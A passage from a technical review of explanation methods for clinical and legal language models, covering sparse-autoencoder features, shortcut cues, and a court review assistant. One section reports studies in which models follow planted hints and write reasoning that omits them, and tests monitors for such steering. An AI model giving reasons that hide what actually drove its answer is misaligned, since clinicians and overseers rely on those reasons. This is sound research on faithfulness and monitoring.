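| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

In the first row, subtraction raised AUROC from 0.832 to 0.858, but deleting text gave 0.855 without an autoencoder. Deletion did worse than ordinary training in the other three rows, so it is not a reliable substitute. Subtraction is not entirely reliable either, since it lowered AUROC in three of eight settings. With the Matryoshka autoencoder at layer 11 of Clinical-Longformer, it also lowered the F1 at the best threshold from 0.329 to 0.276.

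The ordinary training in the first row is also a weak baseline. To make the comparison fair, Mu and Chen froze the same lower layers in both versions, which left very little of ClinicalBERT to train. When they froze only the first four layers, ordinary training reached 0.842, which reduces the gain from subtraction at layer 11 from 0.026 to 0.016.

Mu and Chen used a paired bootstrap to test whether the differences could be due to the choice of test notes. They drew 10,000 random samples from the test notes, with replacement, and compared the two models on each. The AUROC improvement in the first row had a p-value of 0.0002, and four of the eight AUROC comparisons had p-values below 0.05. None of the eight comparisons reached that level for F1 at the best threshold or for the area under the precision-recall curve, which matters more when so few patients die. All the models came from a single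 random seed, so these tests don't measure variation between training runs.

Calibration improved more consistently. Expected calibration error fell in seven of the eight settings, all with p-values below 0.001, and rose slightly in the other (TopK at layer 8 of ClinicalBERT). But the error was still between 0.13 and 0.35, which is very poor when fewer than 4% of patients die. Giving every patient a risk of 3.6%, the death rate in the test notes, would produce a calibration error of about zero and a Brier score of 0.035, better than the lowest score of any model in the study (0.051). Calibration was probably poor because training counted each death about 27 times as heavily as each survival, which inflates the predicted risks. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards might improve calibration more than removing artefacts does.

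A further experiment does suggest that the choice of features to subtract matters. On ClinicalBERT, subtracting artefact features improved F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, while subtracting the same number of mortality-related features lowered both. The experiment did not include a comparison with a random set of the same size, which would show whether subtracting almost any features of little importance helps.

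### Checking the names against the notes

Mu and Chen also calculated how much each feature contributed to a patient's score. The method is gradient times input, applied to features instead of words:

A_j = Σ z_j × (gradient of the score · d_j)

where the sum covers all the tokens in the note. On 30 notes, they compared these attributions with the actual change in the score when they removed each feature. The two rankings were almost the same (a correlation of 0.976), although the attributions were off in size by 38% on average.

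Some of the features seem to affect the predicted risk of death in medically sensible ways. Features for palliative care, metastatic cancer and kidney failure raised it, and features for walking independently lowered it. Another feature that raised the risk has a doubtful name, "COPD exacerbation", which refers to a lung disease. Its sample passage is "temp > 101.5, worsening pain", followed by a mention of drainage. This looks like the standard advice on when a patient at home should call the doctor, and is unrelated to lungs. The feature's longer description mentions only worsening or new symptoms. The labelling model seems to have linked "worsening" to "exacerbation" and then picked a diagnosis code that contains the word.

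In the fuller list, the feature that raised the risk score most was active on mentions of a soft abdomen, which is a normal finding. Another was active when a patient's condition had improved. These features may reflect how doctors write about very sick patients, or their names may be wrong. Either way, a doctor who saw only the names beside a risk score would be misled, so the software should also show the passages that activated each feature.

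No clinician checked the names. The three runs agreed well, but they used the same language model on the same ten passages, so they could easily have repeated the same mistake. The model also classed between 71% and 80% of all features as related to mortality, which suggests that its standard was loose.

Some of the subtracted features may carry real evidence. One was active on a ticked box after the words "services considered?", and whether staff considered a service could well be related to how ill the patient was. Others, such as the de-identification features, may hardly matter for this task, because their sample passages contain MIMIC-III's bracketed placeholders, whereas MIMIC-IV replaces names with underscores.

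Mu and Chen also tested the trained models on 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III. In the first row's setting, AUROC rose from 0.826 to 0.842, and F1 fell from 0.297 to 0.293. They rightly do not call this a test of distribution shift, because both collections come from the same Boston hospital and cover overlapping years. A layout habit shared by all the hospital's doctors would help a model on both collections. The main reason to suppress formatting is that it may differ at other hospitals, so testing whether suppression helps requires notes from another hospital.

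### Features for diagnosis codes and for race

Attention-based highlights for ICD codes often fall on words with no medical meaning. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) give the example of "and", which was highlighted for a wound infection after surgery. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the token vectors of PLM-ICD's encoder and found that the vector at "and" contained a feature for wounds that fail to heal. The network had presumably copied this information from neighbouring words.

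To link features to codes, they subtracted one feature at a time and recorded how far the probability of each code fell. For instance, removing a depression feature should lower the probability of depressive disorders but not of wound infection. Combined with attention highlights, these features were better than whole words at lowering the probability of the right code without affecting the others.

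Wu and colleagues report that their features explain 91% of highlighted stop words (words such as "and" or "the"). They counted a word as explained if the code was among the ten they had linked to one of the word's strongly active features. However, they seem to have built those links from the same test notes, so the network's response to a feature helped determine whether that feature counted as explaining the network's output. The result shows that a highlighted "and" can carry medical information, but no coder took part in this test, so it does not establish whether a coder would find the explanation convincing.

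Ahsan and Wallace looked for features linked to race in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of the language model Gemma 2. They used MIMIC-III discharge summaries for patients who had described themselves as Black or White. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. For each summary, they recorded the highest activity of every feature and trained a simple classifier to predict race from these values. The most predictive feature was active on "African American". On its own, it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger.

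In the smaller model, the same feature was active on mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration and altercations with the police. Ahsan and Wallace saw similar associations in the larger model. Researchers could not have found these associations by deleting words that name a race, since "incarceration" is not one of those words.

They then artificially increased the feature's activity, a technique called steering, and asked the models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Steering with a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. None of the models' written reasons mentioned race.

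Ahsan and Wallace overstate the experiment's precision when they describe it as manipulating only the patient's race. The feature also responds to violence and arrest, so increasing it may suggest those things to the model directly. They also chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced, so the 51 and 80 points do not indicate how large the effect would be for real patients. Writing "African-American" or "White" into the same note would test the effect of race more directly, and they edited notes this way for other tasks. The steering experiment is better evidence that the model associates race with violence internally.

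Removing the feature reduced bias in a simple task. When the smaller model generated fictional patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and removing the feature lowered it to 46%. But on more realistic tasks, such as assessing a patient's risk from a real note, removing the feature did not reliably reduce bias. The model may store race in several features, or infer it again in later layers from the rest of the note.

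### From a suspicion to a finding

A feature's name, an odd highlight or a lawyer's hunch can suggest that a classifier relies on a particular cue. Confirming this takes four steps. The Strasbourg network's apparent reliance on the word "represented" can serve as an example.

The first step in testing a suspected cue is to state it so precisely that a program can check for it, for example "the first paragraph of the facts contains 'represented by'". The second is to check whether the pattern still occurs with the label in new cases. This matters most after a search through many patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava, whose UNMASK system automates much of this work, had 172 candidate patterns and three labels, or 516 possible links. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 26 would look significant by chance even if none were real. They corrected for the number of tests and then required each link to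 appear again in a held-out 30% of the texts.

A quick check at this point can save a lot of editing. The researcher takes cases where the cue points to the wrong label, such as violation cases that contain the phrase, and compares them with violation cases that don't. If the network wrongly predicts "non-violation" more often when the phrase is present, it may be using the phrase. This is not yet proof, because the two sets of cases can differ in other ways.

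The third step is to edit the pattern in or out without changing the right answer, and the fourth is to compare the effect with that of a matched control edit. Suppose a researcher inserts the stock sentence about the applicant's lawyer into 200 violation cases, and the predicted probability of a violation falls by 20 points on average. Inserting an equally long and irrelevant sentence in the same place lowers it by 4 points, so the effect specific to the stock sentence is 16 points. If the difference between the two edits has a standard deviation of 40 points across the cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 22 points. Without the control, the researcher would have counted the effect of inserting any unexpected sentence as part of the stock sentence's effect.

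Ravuru and Srivastava tested their system on general English, not on legal or medical documents. One pattern in the sentence-pair task described earlier was that the two sentences share more than two words. This only weakly indicated that the second sentence follows, since 39% of such pairs had that label, compared with a third of all pairs. Yet when a language model rewrote the sentences to remove the overlap, BERT's probability for "follows" fell by 15.0 points on average, the largest drop among the ten patterns.

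The strongest correlation in the data gave a much less certain result. When the first sentence contained a word such as "always" and the second a word such as "never", 83% of pairs were contradictions. Removing this pattern lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points, but only 27 edits were usable and the change was not statistically significant. Ravuru and Srivastava classify the pattern as unused, but "untested" would be safer because they estimate that a sample of this size had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect that large.

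The 15-point estimate for word overlap may be too high. The change was compared with zero, so the estimate includes any effect of rewriting itself, and a paraphrase may be harder to recognise as following from the first sentence. The right answer may also have changed in some pairs. When a person checked 50 edited pairs, the original label no longer clearly held for 5 of them. But the same edits to three other patterns lowered BERT's probabilities by 7 to 10 points and had no significant effect on RoBERTa, so rewriting does not always lower a model's confidence.

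Removing a cue can also fail to reveal that a model relies on it if other words can take its place. On film reviews, removing groups of words such as "superb" and "excellent" barely changed BERT's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava treat this as a success, because such words are real evidence of a good review and their system correctly did not label them shortcuts. However, the edited reviews still had to be positive, so BERT probably relied on other words instead. A classifier of court documents that relies on five equally predictive stock phrases could pass a separate deletion test for each phrase and still fail when all five are missing.

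Even a perfect edit shows only that the model uses the pattern, so a lawyer or doctor has to judge whether the pattern is misleading.

### Removing the cue

Deleting a confirmed cue from the documents is the obvious repair and the easiest for others to check. It works best when the cue is separate from the content, like a paragraph number. In the Strasbourg and spine-surgery studies, other words still carried the same information after the deletion. In Mu and Chen's experiments, deletion lowered AUROC in three of four settings, perhaps because some of the layout helped the encoder process the note.

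Reweighting the training documents works only if some of them break the pattern. Some violation cases in the Strasbourg data do contain "represented", so training could count them more heavily. But none of the inadmissible cases is a violation, so no weighting can break the link between inadmissibility and the label. (Simulated notes by other caregivers, described earlier, are one way to fill an empty group.)

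Retraining only the last layer takes less compute. The encoder stays fixed, and the last layer is retrained on equal numbers of documents with and without the cue for each label. This works if the encoder already represents the real evidence separately from the cue, because retraining then only has to give the evidence more weight.

Ravuru and Srivastava compared several repairs on the sentence pairs and on a collection of online comments. The model has to detect abuse in the comments, but it tends to treat any mention of a group such as Muslims as a sign of abuse. These are BERT's accuracies on the group it classified least accurately, averaged over three training runs.

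| Repair | Sentence pairs (%) | Online comments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| Reweighting, plus a model that sees only the cues | 73.2 | 64.7 |
| Retraining the last layer | 37.9 | 71.8 |
| Erasing the cues from the document's vector | 35.2 | 65.4 |

(In the second row, a small extra model learns to predict the label from the cues alone, so the main model has less reason to learn them.)

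Retraining the last layer was the best of these repairs on the comments but made results much worse on the sentence pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that this is because mentions of groups mainly affect one label, while the cues in sentence pairs are spread across all three labels and the last layer alone cannot separate them. The worst-performing group of sentence pairs has only 87 examples, but the gap is too large to be noise.

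After last-layer retraining, BERT's sensitivity to edits fell by 62%, apparently measured on the sentence pairs, but its accuracy on the worst-off group collapsed. A developer who looked only at the 62% drop would have thought the repair had worked. The edit test therefore has to be used alongside ordinary accuracy and a score for each group.

Erasure can remove a lot of real evidence. The method finds the directions in the vector that best predict the cue and removes them. When Ravuru and Srivastava deliberately applied it to words of praise and criticism in film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. The same could happen in a hospital if someone mistook a drug name for a misleading cue. Adversarial training, which the Strasbourg researchers used to reduce their model's reliance on the respondent state, carries a similar risk.

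People can also switch features off by hand. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) trained small convolutional networks with only 30 features in front of the final layer. For each feature, they drew a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most. Ten online workers said which label, if any, the cloud suggested. If the majority disagreed with how the network used the feature, the researchers set its weights to zero and retrained the final layer.

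They tried this on the old internet posts about Christianity and atheism, where the network had learned to treat people's names as signs of atheism. They removed about 14 of the 30 features based on the votes. F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on similar posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects. One would expect a small loss on familiar data and a gain elsewhere after removing a misleading cue. A developer who tested only on similar posts would have seen only the loss and rejected the repair.

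Some features that looked irrelevant were useful. In an experiment with product reviews, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues switched off the ten features that workers had rated lowest, and performance dropped slightly.

One feature can also combine a cue with real evidence. In a network that distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses', some features responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise". Most workers kept these features because they were about surgery. Removing the features that workers did reject still reduced the differences in error rates between men and women. One annotator then removed every feature with prominent gendered phrases, which reduced the differences further and lowered F1 only from 0.950 to 0.933.

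On abusive posts, the workers' votes made gender bias worse. They switched off 12 features on average but kept those that responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", since the phrases really are abusive. The retrained final layer then had fewer features and probably relied more on the ones that mixed abuse with gender. Reducing the bias required a much stricter rule, which removed 18 of the 30 features and lowered F1 by 4%.

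A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate such mixtures, but it replaces 30 word clouds with thousands of features, far more than a panel of people could review. Mu and Chen therefore used a language model to name the features. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that for BERT it would be more practical to switch off attention heads, the parallel units within each layer that pass information between tokens. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* reports some success with this on film reviews in which actors' names served as the cue. Certain heads focused on the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the rest of the review, and switching those heads off reduced the effect. The researchers knew which words to trace because they had chosen the cue.

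## Reasons and quotations written by language models

Inspecting or removing a network's features requires access to its weights, which the developers of most commercial language models do not release. Users can instead prompt a model to give reasons for its answer in ordinary sentences, which a lawyer or doctor can read without technical training. But these reasons may not describe what produced the answer.

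### Reasoning, justifications and quotations

Suppose a hospital asks a language model whether a discharge summary supports the code for pneumonia. The model may write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Because the model generates each token based on the ones before it, this reasoning can affect the answer. It may reveal, for example, that the model mistook a past infection for a current one. But it may leave out something that affected the answer, or include steps that made no difference.

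A justification written after the answer cannot have affected it. The model may still give the true reason, but it may also produce whatever argument best fits the label. *JPO* (2026), a paper on predicting criminal judgments, describes this problem in explanations that one model wrote to train another. The first model was given the correct verdict, and its early explanations reasoned backwards from it.

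Quotations are easier to check than reasons, because a reader can see whether they appear in the document. They can direct a medical coder to the right line of a long record. But a model can choose a code for one reason and then find a sentence that supports the code, so a quotation does not show that the quoted line affected the choice.

### Planting a cue

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful by adding a cue to a question, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the reasons mention the cue. In an early version of this test, Atanasova and colleagues (2023) inserted random adjectives into short texts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that they counted an explanation as unfaithful if the label changed and the new explanation did not contain the inserted word. *Thought Branches* (2025) credits Turpin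 and colleagues (2023) and Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) with showing that a hint can change a model's answers even when its reasoning never mentions the hint.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 200 medical questions, then repeats each one with an added sentence saying that a colleague favours a particular wrong option. The cue changes 40 answers to that option, and the model's stated reasons mention the colleague in 10 of them, a mention rate of 25%. The other 160 answers are no evidence either way, because nothing suggests that the cue affected them.

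In 30 of the 40 changed answers (75%), the reasons don't mention the cue, but those 30 are only 15% of all 200 answers. The 15% depends partly on how rarely the model followed the cue, so it can be low even if the reasons are usually unfaithful. With only 40 changed answers, the 95% interval for the 25% mention rate runs from about 14% to 40%. The researcher should also ask the original questions twice, since some answers may change by chance.

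A model can also mention a cue without relying on it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses clinical cues such as a colleague's opinion or a patient's belief. A second model judges whether the cue influenced the answer, served only as a final check, appeared in the reasoning without determining the answer, or never appeared.

### What models leave out

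The largest of the recent medical tests used 8,627 multiple-choice questions. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added a one-sentence cue to each question, either false clinical evidence for a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. They checked 1,153 of the questions for any mention of the cue.

| Model | Chose the wrong option, evidence / assertion (%) | Cue missing from the visible response, evidence / assertion (%) |
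|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63 / 73 | 10 / 73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43 / 62 | 54 / 93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 / 49 | 52 / 87 |

All three models followed the bare assertion more often than the false evidence, and mentioned it less often. The last column includes answers that did not follow the cue, so a missing mention is not always a failure. But 87% of GPT-5.4's responses did not mention the assertion, and 61% of those chose the asserted option. It therefore gave the asserted wrong answer without mentioning the assertion on about 53% of the questions. The equivalent figure for false evidence was about 1%.

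The reasoning before the response was much more informative. For the two models that expose their reasoning, only 2% to 19% of the reasoning texts omitted the cue. OpenAI does not release GPT-5.4's full reasoning, so a hospital using that model would see only the response.

Commercial models also did poorly when given a very direct hint. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, adding a line that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option 74%, 80% and 85% of the time, respectively. Claude's explanations acknowledged the hint in 51% of cases, while the other two models' almost never did. Acknowledging the hint more often did not make Claude more accurate. The hint looked like part of the user's instructions, so these figures may overstate how readily the models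 would follow a mistaken remark in a patient's notes.

Results vary widely with the model and the hint. *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven types of hint on 1,804 medical questions. GPT-4o scored 20% to 30% for acknowledging hints that changed its answer, and QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, scored up to 84%. The printed formula divides by all questions, so the score would be low for a hint that rarely changed answers, even if the reasoning always mentioned it. QwQ-32B also resisted hints better than average, so its high score makes more sense if the researchers divided by changed answers only.

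The source of a cue also affects how often a model follows it. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's test, attributing the assertion to an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 points, while attributing it to the patient raised the rate by 4. *Lie to Me* (2026), which includes a hint from a supposed Stanford professor, notes that more explicit wording may increase both how often models follow hints and how often they mention them. Mention rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

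### Influence without a mention

Some researchers object that counting how often a model mentions a hint is too strict a test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives examples in which a hint changes the reasoning but the model never mentions the hint. In one, the model skips options it would otherwise have considered and goes on to the hinted answer. Such reasoning may accurately show the steps to the answer but omit why the model took them.

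Linzmayer and Elhadad tested this on 40 reasoning texts in which the smallest model had reached the wrong option without mentioning the cue. They cut each text off at various points, attached the beginning to the same question without the cue, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the wrong answer still came up often, the reasoning must have carried the cue's influence. The probability of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the text when the cue was false evidence, and almost three-quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion. They did not run the same test on reasoning from questions without a cue, so the late rise may partly reflect how models normally settle on an answer.

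Another approach is to change facts already in the question. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much each concept in a medical question affects a model's answer with how much influence the model's explanations attribute to that concept. On 30 questions, GPT-3.5 had a moderate faithfulness score of 0.50, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. The 90% interval for GPT-3.5 ran from 0.18 to 0.77, so the sample is too small to rank the models confidently.

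### Legal authorities and changed facts

*Cited but Not Consulted*, the study of substituted legal authorities mentioned earlier, compares a model's answers to two questions about the same facts. In one pair, the models had to decide whether the facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention, on private and family life, and whether they violated Article 3, on torture. For six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the verdict changed in 31% to 59% of cases. When the question was about Article 8, the models named it in their reasoning in at least 80% of cases. This is unimpressive, because the question contained the article and the prompt told the models to name their authority. An unchanged verdict is not necessarily a fault, since "no violation" may be right for both articles.

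The paper therefore looked separately at cases where the correct answers differed. A task about confidentiality agreements had 12 such cases per model, and the verdict changed in 50% to 67% of them. Ordinary mistakes could produce much the same result. The models were right on 58% to 77% of questions in the full task. If a model is right 70% of the time on two yes-or-no questions with opposite answers, and its errors are unrelated, its answers will differ 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The test cannot distinguish a model that ignores the obligation from one that considers it and gets the answer wrong.

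For *JPO*, legal experts instead edited one decisive fact in each of 500 criminal cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. After the paper's full training method, the model changed its cited article, charge or sentence as the law would require in 83% of cases, compared with 61% after ordinary fine-tuning and 43% for the original model. This is good evidence that training made the model more responsive to the facts, but a model that gave no reasons could pass the same test.

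### Whether reasoning improves accuracy on clinical text

Asking a model to explain its reasoning can also change its answer. In the drug-use study described earlier, step-by-step reasoning reduced false reports. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, found that it usually lowered scores across a much wider range of tasks. They tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from patient records, case reports and online consultations. Each model did the tasks once when told to give only the answer and once when told to work step by step.

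Under the step-by-step instruction, average scores fell for 82 of the 95 models and rose by 0.1 to 2.2 points for the other 13. The table gives some of the average scores out of 100.

| Model | Answer only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.9 | 36.8 |
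| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.1 | 36.2 |

Weaker models lost more on average, although the two Qwen models in the table go against that trend. In closer analyses of selected models, the loss was greater when the reasoning was longer and smaller when the reasoning stayed close to the medical concepts in the document. Numbers, units and abbreviations for laboratory tests were more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers. These are correlations, so they do not show that shortening the reasoning would help.

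The study also mixed very different tasks. Some involved diagnosis, but others involved extracting details or writing summaries, which are scored against a reference answer and where extra reasoning may help little. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 normally reason before answering, so for them the study probably compared some reasoning with more reasoning. Wu and colleagues did not try worked examples or tune the prompts, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. A hospital should therefore test both instructions on its own task before deciding that visible reasoning is worth using.

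### Checking quotations

When a language model is told to quote a document exactly, a program can check each quotation by searching the document for it and rejecting it if it is absent. Afolabi and colleagues asked for up to five reasoning steps, each with an unbroken passage copied from the question, including capitals and punctuation. Clinical notes may need a looser search, because a line break or a corrected misspelling would make a genuine quotation fail. But if the search ignores small words, "evidence of fracture" could match "evidence of no fracture".

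A genuine quotation may still fail to support the label. Suppose a note reads "Father had a myocardial infarction at 52", and the model assigns the patient a code for a heart attack, quoting "had a myocardial infarction". The program will find those words and accept them. Likewise, a judgment might read "The Government submitted that the applicant had been free to leave." Quoting only the last seven words turns one side's argument into a fact. Showing the whole sentence would help, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the label. (A later section covers a court assistant that cites the parties' filings.)

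Checking a model's quotations against the document also cannot reveal a passage that the model missed. If a discharge summary records kidney failure on its third page and the model does not assign the code for it, there is no quotation to check. A model could quote "treated for suspected pulmonary embolism" correctly but miss a later note that a scan had ruled it out.

Afolabi and colleagues also used the quotations to test faithfulness. They blanked out the quoted passages one at a time and asked the question again, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time. They see this as a sign that the stated reasons often did not determine the answers. However, as in the deletion tests described earlier, the remaining evidence may be enough to support the same answer. A model that used a baby's silver hair to diagnose a rare syndrome could still reach that diagnosis from the other signs in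 the question.

They also claim that removing passages improved answers more often than it harmed them, but they compare two rates with different denominators, and accuracy fell slightly for all three models. For ChatGPT-5, the rate of improvement is based on only eight questions that it originally got wrong.

Errors in the surrounding reasoning can be much more common than a search for quoted words would suggest. Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to check reasoning about mortality and diagnosis from MIMIC records for claims that neither the input nor medical knowledge supported. o3 flagged such claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning texts, 23.1% of Qwen2.5-72B's, 25.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's and 27.5% of those from Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model. A clinical expert reviewed a sample of 200 and agreed with about 97% of the flags. This suggests few false alarms but does not show how many unsupported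 claims o3 missed.

The expert also noticed that models sometimes treated a patient's past condition as current. A quotation check would not catch this, because the condition appears in the record.

### Checking the reasons themselves

Written reasons can be useful even if they are unfaithful. A lawyer can check whether the document says that police held a man for three days without charge, and whether that supports the label. If both are true, the reason is good regardless of how the model arrived at the label. This is a sensible argument for showing reasons, but it works only if readers can recognise that the reasons given for a bad answer are bad.

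Linzmayer and Elhadad tested how often a smaller language model, GPT-4.1 mini, could recognise that something other than the clinical evidence had steered an answer, without seeing the planted cue or the correct answer. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary answers, it caught 46% of the steered ones when given gpt-oss-120b's full reasoning. Adding a description of typical warning signs raised this to 78%, but the researchers had developed the description from the same data. When given visible responses instead, the model caught at most 32%, even with the description.

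A human reader also needs enough expertise to notice a problem. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the commercial models' answers to 30 patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople found all three about equally trustworthy and easy to understand. The physicians flagged invented facts in less than 1% of their ratings for each model. The answers were short replies to online posts, so the rate is weak evidence of how often models would invent facts when reasoning from a long hospital record.

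People may also trust a system more because it gives reasons, even if the reasons are baseless. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. They then showed everyone predictions that were right only half the time, and gave 40 of the participants plausible explanations unrelated to how the predictions were made. Those given explanations followed the predictions less often but reported more trust. Only 31 participants completed the trust questionnaire. The group given explanations had also been slower and more accurate before seeing any, so the results may partly reflect existing differences between the groups.

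Research on legal reasoning often doesn't check whether the argument is sound, which would matter most to a lawyer. Medvedeva criticises studies that score generated reasoning by how many words it shares with a reference text. "The detention was lawful" and "The detention was unlawful" share three of their four words but have opposite meanings. Legal experts can assess the argument properly, but she notes that this is expensive, subjective and impractical on a large scale.

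A sound reason for one decision may not indicate how the model will treat the next person. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests this by having a judge model predict another model's answer to a related question, with and without the explanation of its original answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that explanations do help with such predictions, but gives a counterexample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and cited their occupation as the main reason. The prediction reversed when the researchers changed the person from White and never married to Black and divorced, but kept the occupation the same. Checking the original explanation against the person's occupation would not have exposed this problem. Because both details changed at once, the example does not establish which one mattered.

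## Whether explanations help legal reviewers catch errors

A good explanation should make a reviewer more willing to accept a correct label and less willing to accept a wrong one. A study therefore has to report reviewers' performance separately for correct and incorrect labels. It also needs a group that sees the model's label without the explanation, and ideally another that works without the model.

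Suppose three groups of reviewers sort the same 100 documents, and the model labels 80 of them correctly. The table shows how many each group sorts correctly.

| What reviewers see | Model right (80 documents) | Model wrong (20 documents) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document only | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Document and label | 70 | 11 | 81 |
| Document, label and explanation | 76 | 7 | 83 |

The explanation raises average accuracy from 81% to 83%, but it also increases over-reliance. Reviewers who see it accept 13 of the 20 wrong labels, compared with 9 for those who see only the label. (Reviewers working alone also get 5 of these documents wrong, so the model's advice accounts for about 8 of the 13.)

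The average rises only because the model is usually right. If the model were right half the time on a new set of documents, and the reviewers trusted it as much as before, their accuracy would be 65%, which is 10 points lower than when they work alone.

### A court assistant that cites the filings

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment on legal review. Courts can grant a default judgment when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. The paper studied claims by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff usually have to notice defects themselves. They have about four minutes per case, and the files average 55 pages.

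The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had a major defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a lawsuit filed after the legal deadline. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32%, the plaintiff should have had to correct an error before judgment. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, covered 100 cases and found 4 with a major defect, 4 that needed a reduced amount and 37 that needed a correction. Law students checked the cases, spending about 14 minutes on each case, and the majority view of three students set the final label for each requirement. Two students agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement, so some of the labels are open to dispute.

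The team then built an assistant to check seven legal requirements. Software converts the filings to text and splits them by page. For each question, such as whether the plaintiff gives a date for the last payment, it retrieves the 4 or 10 most relevant pages. A language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the relevant quotations and tables. A program searches the filings for each one, replaces it with the exact original wording if it finds it, and discards it otherwise. GPT-4.1 then uses the remaining evidence to write "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and a short explanation with citations. The user can click a citation to open the original page.

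The model selects its evidence before it writes the recommendation, so the evidence can influence the recommendation. However, the model may misread the evidence or never receive the relevant page. Worledge and colleagues chose citations because earlier studies had found that highlights of influential words and free-form explanations increased over-reliance, while evidence that users could check themselves reduced it.

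### What the assistant changed

Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training, designed with a court attorney who specialises in these cases. They randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes for each. The analysis compares 204 case evaluations from each group. (That is 408 in total, although 66 students with 12 cases each would produce 792. The paper does not explain the difference, but the researchers may have kept only evaluations with a match in the other group.)

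Students with the assistant were accurate on about 94% of requirements, compared with about 88% without it. This is a gain of 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0% in relative terms. In the earlier version, which used 217 evaluations per group, the gain was 4.9 points, or 5.6% in relative terms. Students with the assistant also spent about 13 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement.

A reviewer who marked every requirement as satisfied would also have scored 94%, because only 89 of the 1,428 requirements (seven in each of 204 evaluations) had a defect. The next table therefore separates the defects students found from the valid items they wrongly rejected. The counts are back-calculated from the paper's precision, recall and accuracy.

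| Requirement | Defects | Found, without / with assistant | Wrongly rejected, without / with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 32 | 29 / 31 | 42 / 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 / 12 | 25 / 9 |
| Amount requested | 18 | 11 / 17 | 13 / 18 |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 11 / 12 | 26 / 9 |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 3 / 3 | 22 / 11 |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | n/a | 10 / 4 |
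| Sworn declaration | 0 | n/a | 7 / 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 / 75 | 145 / 77 |

Students with the assistant made 76 fewer errors. They rejected 68 fewer valid items but found only eight more defects. Six of those eight concerned one requirement, that the plaintiff request no more than the original complaint allowed. (The paper mistakenly describes the change on that requirement as one or two cases.) For the most serious defects, which should have prevented judgment altogether, students found 8 of 11 without the assistant and 9 of 11 with it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the assistant prevented unfounded objections, but much weaker evidence that it helped students protect defendants from bad claims.

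That balance might be different in the real court. The students without the assistant rejected many cases, while the court had rejected none of the default judgment requests that the researchers sampled, even though six had a major defect. Court staff miss more defects than these students did, so a tool that flags defects could help them more.

### When the assistant was wrong

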